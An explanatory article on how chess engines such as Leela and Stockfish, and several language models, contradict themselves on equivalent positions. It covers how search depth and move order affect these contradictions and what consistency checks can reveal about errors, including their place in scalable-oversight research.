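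The observation covers only one pair, which the authors picked because it was striking. The player used a different copy of Leela and did not report its evaluations at 400 nodes, so some of the improvement may come from the network rather than the extra search. A forced win is also an easy case, because it moves both evaluations toward the same end of the scale. A balanced middlegame without a decisive move has no comparable result for the two searches to converge on.

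Repeating the four main checks at this depth would have taken about 48 billion nodes at 12,000 per search, compared with about 1.6 billion at 400 per search. Fluri and colleagues published no results by node count for position mirroring or forced moves, so the example is the only evidence on how search affects mirrored pairs.

### Board transformations improve less

Results for rotated and reflected boards exist at only two search budgets. The main October experiment used 400 nodes, and the random search that served as a baseline for the genetic algorithm used 1,600.

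| Threshold | 400 nodes (200,000 boards) | 1,600 nodes (50,000 boards) | Drop | Drop for recommended moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20.2% | 15.0% | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.1 | 6.1% | 3.8% | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.5 times | 3.3 times |

Quadrupling the search removed only about a quarter of the violations at the 0.05 threshold. The corresponding power-law exponents are between 0.2 and 0.35, less than half of those for recommended moves over the same range.

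The two columns come from different random samples, but sampling error is small at the lower thresholds, because a rate of 15.0% on 50,000 boards has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. It would matter more if the columns covered different transformations. The October baseline probably covered all seven, as the 400-node experiment did, but if it used only the half turn, the like-for-like improvement would be even smaller than 1.3 times.

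Search may help less on the artificial boards because they are unfamiliar to the network. Every position the search reaches from a pawnless board is also pawnless, so extra nodes mostly add estimates for positions that were rare in training. Most continuations from a master-game position, by contrast, resemble the training games. This explanation is an inference, which could be tested by running the recommended-move check on the artificial boards at several search budgets.

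### Projecting the trend to tournament budgets

In the main engine tournaments, Leela searches far more than 3,200 nodes per move. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) gives averages of 81.7 moves and 4 hours 22 minutes per game for that TCEC final, or about 96 seconds per move for each engine. This fits the time limit of 120 minutes per engine plus 10 seconds per move in Lichess' *TCEC Season 21 Superfinal*.

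Leela Chess Zero's tournament record lists hardware and settings but no node counts. In the forum thread *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480*, started by Cscuile (2018), another user wrote that Leela mostly searched more than 800,000 nodes per move at TCEC. At the chess player's pace of 12,000 nodes in a few seconds, a consumer card would search roughly 300,000 nodes in 96 seconds. Both figures are rough, but they put a tournament search in the hundreds of thousands of nodes.

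Extending the three powers to 800,000 nodes gives these violation rates:

| Threshold | Measured at 3,200 nodes | Projected at 12,000 | Projected at 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.5% | 3.2% | 0.35% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.18% | 0.006% |
| 0.25 | 0.03% | 0.009% | 0.0002% |

A rate of 0.0002% is about one position in 500,000. Leela makes around 8,000 moves in a 100-game final, so if those positions resembled the sample, the chance of at least one recommended-move violation above 0.25 would be under 2%.

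The projection is unreliable, mainly because it extrapolates so far. The powers come from three doublings of search, and reaching 800,000 nodes takes another eight, each of which magnifies any error in p. Before rounding, the published 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, and the 0.03% anything from 0.025% to 0.035%. Rounding alone allows a power between 0.70 and 1.11 at the 0.25 threshold, and a projected rate between one position in 140,000 and one in 1.8 million.

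The severe violations are too rare to support any projection. At 3,200 nodes the rate above 0.5 is below 0.01%, and the rate above 0.75 is zero, which cannot be plotted on a logarithmic axis. Finding no cases in 400,000 independent positions would still be consistent with a true rate of about three in 400,000. At the mildest threshold the trend may also flatten, since some small differences after a recommended move are not errors that search could remove.

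Tournament nodes also differ somewhat from test nodes. Fluri and colleagues had the network evaluate one position at a time, so the search always had up-to-date results, and turned off early stopping, so each search used its full budget. In the 2024 final (Season 26), Leela sent positions to the network in batches of 160. Its tournament settings include smart pruning, which, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains, ends a search once no other move can overtake the most visited one. Leela also played that final with a BT4 network and a graph search, neither of which the 2023 test used.

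### Playing strength as indirect evidence

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how the accuracy or consistency of Leela's evaluations changes with the node count. Recent work on similar engines mostly measures playing strength, which can show whether the benefit of extra search levels off.

The most detailed figures come from Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, who trained a network of 6.3 million parameters by AlphaZero's method on a single eight-GPU machine. Its rating against Stockfish 13 rose with the search budget:

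| Searches per move | Rating | Gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,456 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 Elo |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 Elo |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 Elo |

The gains shrink, but the larger searches also ran more simulations in parallel, up to 16 at once. Parallel simulations choose their paths without each other's results. In Braun's tests, 16-way parallelism reduced playing strength by about 235 Elo at 100 searches and about 45 at 1,000, although the second figure is within the margin of error. A node in a parallel search can therefore be worth less than a node in a serial one, especially at small budgets.

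Braun also compared the moves chosen at different depths, which is closer to what the recommended-move check tests. At 600 visits, the engine chose the same move as its own 10,000-visit search in only 72.4% of positions. Many of the disagreements were probably between moves of nearly equal value, but a recommendation from a few hundred nodes can clearly still change with more search.

Other measurements disagree about when the gains level off. Alsakka (2026), in *Efficient Thinking*, reports a steady gain of about 55 Elo per doubling up to 12,800 simulations for a network of 3.45 million parameters, with a rating uncertainty of about 100 points. For a 2018 Leela network, Cscuile reported only 1 to 7 Elo per doubling above 400,000 nodes. If consistency levelled off in the same way, the projected rates for tournament budgets would be too low. Strength can also level off for reasons unrelated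 to evaluation errors, such as more draws between strong engines.

More search can sometimes make results worse. In odds chess, where the stronger side starts without one of its pieces, Leela's play improved only up to about 800 nodes per move without its queen, 10,000 without a rook and 20,000 without a knight, according to *Search-contempt* (2025). Beyond these limits, it began to play more like the strongest engines in normal chess, which are weaker at odds chess. Because results against people can worsen while evaluations become more accurate under best play, a strength curve cannot replace a consistency test at high node counts.

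Running that test on random positions would take an enormous amount of computation, because each search uses more nodes while violations become rarer. At 400 nodes per search, finding one recommended-move violation above 0.25 takes about 500 positions, or 400,000 nodes in total. At 3,200 nodes per search, the total is about 21 million. If the trend held, it would be around 800 billion at tournament node counts, two million times the total at 400. Fluri and colleagues expect that, as models improve, such errors may become so rare that only a guided search can find them.

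## Do other chess engines contradict themselves in the same way?

Stockfish also contradicts itself, but in a different pattern from Leela. For the October 2023 revision of their paper, Fluri and colleagues ran the four checks on Stockfish 15.1. At a threshold of 0.05, Stockfish with its neural network violated the position mirroring check in 25.0% of 400,000 positions, compared with 0.4% for Leela.

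Stockfish chooses moves by principal variation search. It explores the possible moves to a certain depth, tracks the best result each player can already force, and drops any line that cannot change the choice. The evaluation it reports comes from the position at the end of the best line it found for both sides, while Leela's is an average over many positions.

Version 15.1 could evaluate the position at the end of a line with either a small neural network called NNUE, which the engine can update with little computation after each move, or a handcrafted formula built from features that human experts chose. Fluri and colleagues tested both.

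### Matching the engines' strength

A fair comparison needs engines of similar strength, and equal node counts don't ensure that. Leela's large network evaluates each position slowly, while Stockfish makes a quick, rough estimate and examines far more positions. Fluri and colleagues therefore gave Stockfish the node budgets at which it scored evenly against 400-node Leela in their matches.

Stockfish needed about 81,000 nodes with the neural network, 200 times Leela's budget, and about 4.1 million with the handcrafted formula, 50 times as many. The larger searches took so much computation that Fluri and colleagues halved the number of game positions for the handcrafted version, from 400,000 to 200,000. Otherwise they reused the Leela positions, and they ran Stockfish on a single thread to make it deterministic.

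The paper's appendix gives the handcrafted version's budget as 4.1 million nodes in the description of the set-up, but as "1400k", or 1.4 million, in the discussion of the results. The larger number is probably right, because it appears several times and is the reason given for using fewer positions. "1400k" may be a typo for "4100k".

### From centipawns to evaluations

Stockfish reports its evaluations in centipawns, and equal differences in centipawns can mean very different changes in the expected result. Going from +200 to -200 turns a likely win into a likely loss, while going from +200 to +600 only makes a likely win more likely. Fluri and colleagues used Stockfish's own formula to convert centipawns into chances of a win, a draw and a loss, then subtracted the chance of losing from the chance of winning to get q.

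To illustrate the effect with an invented curve of the same general shape, let the chance of winning at *x* centipawns be 1 / (1 + e^((100 - x)/50)), and the chance of losing be the same expression with -*x* in place of *x*.

| Two evaluations in centipawns | The same evaluations as q | Evaluation difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and +12 | 0 and 0.05 | 0.05 |
| +200 and -200 | 0.88 and -0.88 | 1.76 |
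| +200 and +600 | 0.88 and 1.00 | 0.12 |
| +600 and +900 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0 |

On this curve, a gap of an eighth of a pawn reaches the lowest threshold when the game is level, while a gap of three pawns has almost no effect in a won position.

Stockfish's converted evaluations are still on a different scale from Leela's. Leela gives exactly 1 or -1 only when it has found a forced checkmate, whereas Stockfish gives a 100% chance of winning as soon as the advantage is large enough. If one search finds a winning line and the other, on the equivalent board, finds only a draw, Stockfish may report 1 and 0. Leela might report 0.7 and 0, because its average would still include the weaker estimates from before it found the win. Fluri and colleagues conclude that this inflates Stockfish's evaluation differences, and they advise against comparing them directly with Leela's. They also take the many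 extreme gaps as a sign that Stockfish's conversion formula is poorly calibrated, meaning that positions it rates as certain wins are not always won.

### The violation rates

The table gives the October 2023 results. The last column shows a rerun of the handcrafted version at the neural version's node budget, on 100,000 game positions and 50,000 artificial boards.

| Check and threshold | Leela, 400 nodes | Stockfish, neural, 81,000 | Stockfish, handcrafted, 4.1 million | Stockfish, handcrafted, 81,000 |
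|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position mirroring, 0.05 | 0.4% | 25.0% | 16.4% | 25.8% |
| Recommended move, 0.05 | 19.5% | 25.6% | 17.0% | 23.2% |
| Forced move, 0.05 | 6.3% | 11.1% | 15.6% | 25.0% |
| Board transformation, 0.05 | 20.2% | 7.5% | 3.7% | 25.9% |
| Position mirroring, 0.25 | 0.01% | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Recommended move, 0.25 | 0.2% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Forced move, 0.25 | 0.05% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
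| Board transformation, 0.25 | 0.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |
| Position mirroring, 0.75 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Board transformation, 0.75 | 0.02% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |

A rate of 25.0% is about 100,000 mirrored pairs, compared with about 1,600 for Leela. The conversion from centipawns probably explains only part of this gap. If it multiplied every small difference by a large factor, neural Stockfish should also have done much worse than Leela on the artificial boards, but its rate there at 0.05 was less than half of Leela's. Leela passes the mirroring check because its network receives almost the same input for a position and its mirrored version. The two engines were equally strong, so playing strength is not a reliable guide to an engine's consistency.

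On the game positions, neural Stockfish's mirroring and recommended-move rates are almost the same at every threshold. They are 25.0% and 25.6% at 0.05, and 4.7% and 5.1% at 0.25. This is possibly because both checks mostly measure how much Stockfish's evaluation changes when anything alters the course of its search.

Of the artificial boards on which neural Stockfish's evaluations differed by more than 0.05, almost half had a difference above 0.25, compared with about 3% for Leela. But differences above 1.0 were rarer than one in 10,000 for Stockfish, so it almost never rated one side as clearly winning on one board and clearly losing on another. These results would arise if Stockfish's evaluations of these boards usually match, except when one search finds a win and the other a draw.

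### More search or a better evaluation?

At equal strength, the handcrafted version contradicted itself less than the neural one on most checks, although its evaluation formula is weaker. The exception was forced moves at the lowest threshold, where the handcrafted version's rate was 15.6% and the neural version's was 11.1%. Fluri and colleagues considered two explanations. The handcrafted formula might react less to the changes that the checks make, or the 50 times larger search might correct the formula's errors.

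To separate the effect of the number of nodes from that of the evaluation function, Fluri and colleagues ran the handcrafted version again with 81,000 nodes. At that node count, the neural version beats it in a large majority of games. The handcrafted version also lost its advantage in consistency. Its inconsistency rates were close to the neural version's for mirroring and recommended moves, more than twice as high for forced moves, and more than three times as high for board transformations. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that the number of nodes matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluation function.

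The mirroring and recommended-move results fit that interpretation, because a much better evaluation made almost no difference to them at 81,000 nodes. The other two checks fit it less well. At the same node count, the better evaluation cut the violation rate for artificial boards from 25.9% to 7.5%, so both search and evaluation matter there.

Extra search also helped Stockfish less than it helped Leela. Increasing the search from 81,000 to 4.1 million nodes cut the handcrafted version's recommended-move inconsistency rate at the 0.05 threshold by about a quarter, from 23.2% to 17.0%. Leela's rate fell by two thirds with only an eightfold increase in search. The comparison holds whether the correct figure for Stockfish's larger budget is 4.1 million or 1.4 million nodes.

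### Tests at a fixed depth

A separate group of software-testing researchers, Méndez and three colleagues, had already tested Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions. *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* reports deviations for every relation they tried. They also ran their tool on Komodo, Houdini and Gull.

Besides position mirroring, the tests used a reflection about the board's central axis, a diagonal reflection for boards without pawns, and a comparison of evaluations around the recommended move. Another test replaced a player's rook with a queen, which should not lower that player's evaluation, and produced very few violations.

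Méndez and colleagues limited the search by depth, the number of half-moves that the engine looks ahead, and set it to 10. They also measured gaps differently from Fluri and colleagues. Two evaluations x and y, in centipawns, count as a violation only if they are too far apart by both of these measures:

|x - y| > ε and |x - y| / (|x| + |y|) > δ

The second condition excludes gaps that hardly matter. With δ = 0.25 and ε = 25, the middle values that the original study often used, evaluations of 1,000 and 1,100 don't count as a violation. They differ by 100, but the ratio is only 100/2,100, or about 0.05. Evaluations of 50 and 150 also differ by 100, but their ratio is 0.5, so they count as a violation.

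Martin and colleagues repeated the study with the original code and data. They obtained nearly the same results under the same conditions, and two runs gave identical numbers. For position mirroring, the violation rate was 30.9% with the strictest thresholds (δ = 0.05, ε = 10) and 10.5% with the loosest (δ = 0.5, ε = 100). Some individual findings were less stable. In one game from the 2021 world championship match, the original study found four violations, the repetition found one, and Stockfish 16 produced none.

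### Deeper searches and positions from real games

Martin and colleagues doubted that tests at a depth of 10 reflected how people use the engine. They interviewed four titled players, two of them grandmasters, and all four considered that depth too shallow. One named 30 as the minimum for serious preparation. The original positions also included many random boards, endings and checkmate problems, and only about 600 came from real games. Martin and colleagues therefore varied the depth, the positions and the version of Stockfish.

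Martin and colleagues expected deeper searches to remove contradictions, but they acknowledge that their results on the original dataset go against this hypothesis. When they raised the depth from 10 to 15 or 20, mirroring violations rose by 6.9% on average over all the threshold settings. Recommended-move violations rose by 5.9%, while violations for the two reflections fell by less than 2%. These figures appear to be percentage points.

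On positions from real games, the same change had the opposite effect:

| Change | Position mirroring | Axis reflection | Recommended move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater depth, original dataset | +6.9 | -1.9 | +5.9 |
| Depth 10 to 20, about 600 game positions | -7.7 | -6.9 | -7.2 |
| Stockfish 16 instead of 15, original dataset, depth 10 | -3.7 | -0.9 | not given |

The rise must therefore come from the random boards, endings and checkmate problems. A plausible reason is that a deeper search is more likely to find a forced mate on one board but miss it on the equivalent one. Martin and colleagues found this kind of gap in more than 3% of random positions at depth 20.

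They then collected 21,000 positions from games on Lichess, starting from moves 10, 20, 30 and 40 and covering players from amateurs to leading grandmasters. At depth 20, the violation rate for the axis reflection averaged 3.4% over all thresholds. When they ignored gaps of 30 centipawns or less, the rate was close to zero. They report similar results for the other relations.

Whether a position passes the check can depend on the exact search depth. For one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish 15 at depth 20 gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns, but gave Black an advantage of 2.17 pawns in the mirrored position. With the middle thresholds, this pair passed at every depth from 12 to 19, failed at 20, 22 and 24, and passed again from 25 to 30.

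Martin and colleagues conclude that every position has a depth beyond which the violations stop. They base this on 200 realistic positions, which Stockfish searched without a depth limit for up to 15 minutes each. The violations stopped in all 200, but up to about 1.5% of similar positions could still be exceptions. New violations could also appear at depths that Stockfish did not reach in 15 minutes.

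Fluri and colleagues' results are compatible with these. Their Stockfish searched 81,000 nodes, which takes a modern processor well under a second. Their lowest threshold may correspond to little more than ten centipawns in a level position, so many of their mild violations would not have counted in the Lichess test. The two studies' percentages cannot be compared directly, because one study fixed the number of nodes and the other fixed the depth.

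### The order of the moves

Martin and colleagues also looked for the cause in Stockfish's code. Before the engine searches a position, it lists the legal moves in a fixed order. If a program goes through the squares from a1 to h8, White's list starts with pieces near White's side of the board. After mirroring, Black's list starts with Black's most advanced pieces, so the two lists contain equivalent moves in different orders.

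In the simplest version of the search, move order would affect only the speed. Stockfish, however, saves time by searching moves late in the list less deeply. Suppose that an engine searches the first two moves ten half-moves deep and all others eight deep, and that it searches a late move again only if the shallow result beats the best so far. Move A is worth 0.3 pawns and move B 0.2. Move C wins a piece, worth 3 pawns, but looks like 0.1 in any search shallower than nine half-moves. The engine reports 0.3 if the list runs A, B, C, but 3 if it runs C, B, A.

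To measure the effect of move order, Martin and colleagues changed the function that generates Stockfish's moves. One modified version sorted the legal moves in a fixed order, and the other sorted them in the corresponding order for the transformed board, so both searches started with equivalent lists. They counted an evaluation gap as explained by move order if it fell to exactly zero.

| Positions | Depth | Mean gap when mirrored, in pawns | Median gap | Gaps explained, mirroring | Gaps explained, axis reflection |
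|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 3.23 | 0.10 | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Random | 20 | 3.66 | 0 | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Lichess | 10 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Lichess | 20 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 4.9% | 5.4% |

At depth 10, move order accounts for nearly all the gaps on random positions and about two thirds of those on game positions. At depth 20, it accounts for very few by the same standard. That share rose to about half for both sets when Martin and colleagues counted any remaining gap below 0.4 pawns as explained.

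The means are much larger than the medians because a few positions have very large gaps, where Stockfish found a checkmate on one board and missed it on the other. These made up more than 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of the Lichess positions. Giving both searches the same move order reduced the gap to under 0.4 pawns in about 45% of these random cases and 60% of the Lichess cases. That leaves about 2% of random positions and 0.2% of Lichess positions unexplained.

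The experiment shows that move order is the main cause at depth 10 and one of several causes at depth 20. Another possible cause is the hash table, where Stockfish stores results for reuse. A position and its mirrored version occupy unrelated places in the table, so a long search may overwrite different results for each. Martin and colleagues did not test this. They also suspect that some of their reflected pairs were not truly equivalent, for example because a pawn ended up farther from promotion. They consider the gaps a property of the search, not a bug.

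Move order also helps explain why Leela does so much better on mirrored positions. In its search, the order of the move list matters only when two moves have equal scores.

### Language models as chess evaluators

In a December 2025 study, Hu and colleagues ran similar checks on six language models: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat, Kimi K2 Turbo and Grok 4.1 Fast. These models do not run a search. Each received a position as text and was asked for an evaluation in centipawns from White's side. Only Gemini reasoned at length before answering.

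The seven test sets had 500 items each and required 6,000 queries per model. Three sets compared a position with its mirrored version, its left-right reflection or, for boards without pawns, its 180-degree rotation. A fourth compared standard notation with a plain English description of the same position. The other three contained pairs of positions one move apart, forced moves, and illegal positions. The forced-move set measured agreement with Stockfish and did not compare evaluations before and after the move, so it did not test consistency.

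The table lists the share of the 500 pairs in which each model gave two ordinary scores within 300 centipawns of each other. Refusals, failed calls and claims of a forced mate count against the model. The last column shows how many of the illegal positions the model rejected.

| Model | Mirroring | Left-right reflection | Rotation | Notation and description | Illegal positions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
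| GPT-5.1 | 71.0% | 73.2% | 2.8% | 97.4% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 65.2% | 3.2% | 94.4% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 77.4% | 76.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% | 44.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 50.0% | 71.0% | 9.0% | 88.2% | 74.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 34.0% | 42.8% | 10.6% | 54.2% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.2% | 27.2% | 3.6% | 59.8% | 96.0% |

A gap of 300 centipawns is roughly the value of a knight or bishop and three times the loosest threshold that Méndez and colleagues applied to Stockfish. Even so, the best language model failed more than a fifth of the mirrored pairs. Some of Kimi's failures came from rate limits, which cut off 452 of its calls.

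Many of the rotation failures began with misreading the board. Together, the six models declined to evaluate 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the same positions before rotation. In 818 of these refusals, the model's response stated that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour. The test boards were also unusual, because Hu and colleagues made them by removing the pawns from positions reached by random moves.

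The first version of the study singled out GPT-5.1 as accurate but unstable, because its average gap on rotated pairs was over 2,500 centipawns, while Claude's was about 630. A later revision withdrew that comparison. The averages included only pairs with two ordinary scores, which left 366 pairs for GPT-5.1 and 48 for Claude, so most of Claude's failures were missing from its average. Across the other four paired sets, models that agreed more with Stockfish were also more consistent, and the two rankings differed only in the order of the top two models.

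A model's consistency on a single position can still differ from its accuracy. In one mirrored pair, Stockfish gave -447 centipawns for the original and +425 for the mirrored version. Claude gave -450 for both, which is accurate for the first board but has the wrong sign for the second. DeepSeek gave -150 and +150, which are consistent but only about a third of Stockfish's values.

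## Does a contradiction prove that the engine is wrong?

Two evaluations that should match but differ cannot both be right, and the size of the gap sets a minimum for the error. Write v for the shared true value and a and b for the two evaluations, all stated from the same player's side. The distance from a to b cannot be greater than the distance from a to v plus the distance from v to b, so the evaluation difference D obeys

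D = |a - b| ≤ |a - v| + |v - b|

If two evaluations that should be equal differ by D, at least one is off by D/2 or more, because two smaller errors would add up to less than D. If Leela gives 0.4 for a board and -0.2 for its rotation, D is 0.6 and one of the two is off by at least 0.3. Both errors are exactly 0.3 if the true value is 0.1, the midpoint, and any other true value makes one of them larger.

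Squared errors show what a consistency check can and cannot detect. With m as the midpoint of the two evaluations,

average of (a - v)² and (b - v)² = (m - v)² + (D/2)²

A consistency check measures D, which gives the last term. The term (m - v)² is the error that the two evaluations share, and it has no effect on D.

The bound also gives a minimum for the average error over a whole sample. The table applies it to the October 2023 violation rates for T807785 at 400 nodes, counting each violation as the smallest size that meets its threshold.

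| Check | Average evaluation difference, at least | Average error, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Forced move | 0.0034 | 0.0017 |
| Position mirroring | 0.00025 | 0.0001 |

For board transformations, the average error covers the original board and the version that differed most from it.

Leela's real errors must be much larger than this. Under perfect play the true value is 1, 0 or -1, so an evaluation of 0.2 is off by at least 0.2 even if the checks find no inconsistency. The checks therefore reveal little about average accuracy. They are more useful for finding single large errors, even for someone who could never beat Leela, because a difference above 1.0 between two evaluations that should match proves that at least one is off by more than 0.5.

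### Which of the two is wrong?

The gap between two inconsistent evaluations does not show which one is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an election. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Every win by at least five points is also a win by at least one, so the first forecast should be at least as high as the second. The forecaster could raise the 40%, lower the 50%, or set both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, setting both to 45% improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it worse.

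Even in that unfavourable case, the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.04 to 0.025. When two evaluations should be equal, replacing both with their midpoint always reduces the squared error, because it removes the (D/2)² term from the formula above.

That guarantee is of little use to a player with one decision to make. Suppose Leela gives 0.9 for a board and 0 for its rotation because only one of the searches found a winning line. The average, 0.45, describes neither a win nor a draw. Searching further or playing through the line by hand is a better way to find out which evaluation is right. If one search reports a forced checkmate, a person can verify it move by move, and if it holds, the other evaluation is wrong.

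### A bug or a feature?

Fluri and colleagues argue that a single contradiction shows that a model cannot be trusted for "absolute correctness". They call the flaws they found in chess engines and language models a major barrier to relying on current models for critical decisions. Martin and colleagues studied similar inconsistencies in Stockfish and called them "a feature, not a bug". They concluded that metamorphic testing is not yet an effective way to find real faults in that engine.

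The disagreement is partly over what counts as a fault. To a programmer, a fault is code that does something its developers did not intend. Stockfish's developers intended it to search late moves less deeply, and the gaps follow from that choice, so they are not faults in this sense. Martin and colleagues point out that a patch could make the move order the same on equivalent boards, but that it would slow the engine down without making it play better. An evaluation can still be far from the true value when all the code works as intended, and the D/2 bound is about that kind of error.

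The move-order experiment doesn't show that the evaluations were right, either. Two searches that go through equivalent moves in the same order make the same mistakes, so their evaluations match even when they are wrong. In the earlier example with moves A, B and C, matching the order makes both searches return 0.3 or both return 3. If both return 0.3, they have both missed that C wins a piece, and the contradiction that was the only visible sign of the mistake is gone.

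Martin and colleagues make a better argument, which is that an engine is meant to give a good evaluation once the search is complete, and its evaluations at low depths are provisional. A user who sees a gap at depth 10 can keep searching. But every user has to stop at some depth, and the Carlsen position passed the mirroring check from depth 12 to 19, then failed it at depth 20 with no sign at depth 19 that it would.

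The argument also applies less well to Leela than to Stockfish. Leela's network can evaluate a board and its rotation differently before any search begins, and extra search reduced these differences much less than it reduced the inconsistencies with recommended moves.

A fixed threshold measures practical harm poorly, as Martin and colleagues' interviews with titled players illustrate. One player said that an advantage of 0.3 pawns can be significant in a quiet opening such as the Italian Game. Another said that even a loss of 5 pawns can be acceptable in a chaotic position, because what matters there is whether a human can find the right moves.

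Fluri and colleagues are right that the evaluations are wrong, but no chess engine meets the standard of "absolute correctness", even one whose evaluations are consistent. Their wider claim about trust depends on how often large errors occur and how much harm each one does. In the 2023 tests, about one recommended move in 500 produced a gap above 0.25. Leela still beats every human at that rate, because they make more and worse mistakes. The same rate could be unacceptable in a task where one wrong decision cannot be undone.

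### What if Leela is predicting its own games?

The proofs behind the checks assume that q estimates the result of perfect play, which is how Fluri and colleagues describe q in their main text. Their appendix defines q as the expected result of the game after a given move but doesn't specify who plays the rest of the game. Because the network learned from self-play, one could defend the engine by interpreting q as a prediction of the result when the engine plays itself.

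On this reading, a position and its rotation can correctly have different evaluations. Suppose that Leela, playing both sides, wins a certain pawnless position 80% of the time and draws the rest, but wins the rotated version only 50% of the time and draws the rest, because its network handles that orientation worse. Evaluations of 0.8 and 0.5 would then both be exact, despite differing by 0.3.

If the defence is right, the evaluations accurately predict the engine's results, but the engine still plays inconsistently. If no player ever made a move that gave away a win or a draw, every game from either board would end in the same result. Different average results therefore mean that some of the games contain mistakes.

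The defence probably also fails for the largest gaps. For both evaluations in the published rotation example to be right, Leela would have to win almost never from one board and most of the time from the other. Fluri and colleagues report no games played out from their paired boards, so it is unknown how close its real results come to that. The defence is weaker still for mirrored positions, because the network receives almost identical inputs and Leela should play the two versions in nearly the same way.

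The defence fails completely for forced moves. Let W(s) be the expected result for the player to move in position s when Leela plays both sides. If m is the only legal move, Leela must play it, so every game that starts from s is a game from the next position with one extra half-move at the beginning. Therefore

W(s) = -W(s after m)

This does not require good or symmetric play, and would hold even for two beginners or two programs that choose moves at random. A gap of 0.25 across a forced move means that at least one evaluation is off by 0.125 or more, even as a forecast of Leela's own games. In the October 2023 results, T807785 had gaps larger than 0.25 in about 200 forced-move positions.

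Leela's network also receives the previous boards, so the engine might play the position after the forced move slightly differently if it had not seen the position before it. This could justify a small gap between the two evaluations, but hardly a drastic one.

Reading q as a prediction of Leela's own play also makes the recommended-move check stricter. If Leela always plays the move it recommends, then W(s) = -W(s after m) holds for that move too, even if the move is bad. Leela would have played the Re8 blunder itself, so its high estimate of Black's chances just before that move was apparently a bad prediction of its own play.

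| Check | If q estimates the result of perfect play | If q estimates the result of Leela's own play |
|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | The values must match | They may differ if Leela plays the two boards differently |
| Position mirroring | The values must match | They may differ if Leela's play depends on colour |
| Forced move | The values must match | The values must match |
| Recommended move | They must match if the move is a best move | They must match if Leela always plays its recommendation |

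### Wrong evaluations and wrong moves

An engine can misjudge a position and still choose the right move, because the choice depends only on how the moves compare. If the true values of two moves are 0.3 and 0.1 and the engine evaluates them at 0.7 and 0.5, both evaluations are off by 0.4, but it still picks the better move.

This is why the authors compared winning chances and not chosen moves. In their online summary, they explain that two engines with very different evaluations can easily choose the same move, and that a tiny change in evaluation can make an engine switch between two equally good moves. A check on moves would miss the first kind of disagreement and raise a false alarm over the second:

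| Evaluations of moves A and B on one board | Evaluations on the equivalent board | Chosen moves | Largest evaluation difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | -0.2 and -0.6 | A and A | 1.1 |
| 0.301 and 0.300 | 0.300 and 0.301 | A and B | 0.001 |

They also wanted an output with many possible values, since two faulty evaluations are then unlikely to agree by accident.

A violation therefore proves that an evaluation is wrong but does not prove that Leela would play a bad move. The Re8 case is unusual because it shows both. Wrong evaluations can still lead to wrong moves, since the search chooses a move by comparing the evaluations of the resulting positions. An error that affects every move equally doesn't change the choice, but an error in only one line can. Anyone who uses the evaluation itself, to decide on a draw offer or to analyse a finished game, gets the wrong number even when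 the move is right.

### Judging a system that outplays its judges

The work of Fluri and colleagues is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise models when people cannot easily tell whether an answer is correct. In some methods in this field, a person works with a capable model to reach reliably correct answers. Consistency checks are instead used to find answers that a person can prove wrong.

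Someone who has just learned the rules can see that rotating a board without pawns leaves the position equivalent. If the engine evaluates the two boards differently, that person can tell there is an error, even when a grandmaster could not judge the evaluation. Match results measure strength over whole games, so they don't show which decisions were mistaken.

Fluri and colleagues list several limits of the method. Violations in strong models are rare, and they do not know whether even a guided search could find the important ones efficiently. The checks also query a model separately about several related inputs, which does not suit forecasts that people act on, because their actions can make the forecast true or false. This problem does not arise in chess analysis, but it would in many other uses.

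The most serious limit of these checks is that an engine can pass them and still be wrong. None of the 400,000 mirrored pairs in the October 2023 results had a difference above 0.75, which makes such contradictions very unlikely in similar positions. Large errors could still be more common, because both evaluations in a pair can share the same error. For example, an engine that turns every pawnless board to a standard orientation would have D = 0 on every rotated pair, but its shared error, m - v, could be just as large as before.

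Improving a model until it passes one check may not make it do better on others. Fluri and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, on questions about future events. They told it to write down the opposite question first and then answer both together, so that its probabilities for an event and its negation would add up to 100%. The table shows the share of tests with a violation score above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

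| Check on GPT-4 | Original instructions | With the negation instruction |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| The same question in different words | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule for two related events | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The targeted check improved, but the other two did not. The increases are small in absolute terms, about five cases each, and the paper presents the result as only a small piece of evidence that improving consistency on one check does not improve it on others.

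### Does consistency go with accuracy?

In chess, the evidence is mixed on whether stronger engines are more consistent. More search made Leela stronger and more consistent on recommended moves, but Stockfish at equal strength was far less consistent than Leela on mirrored positions.

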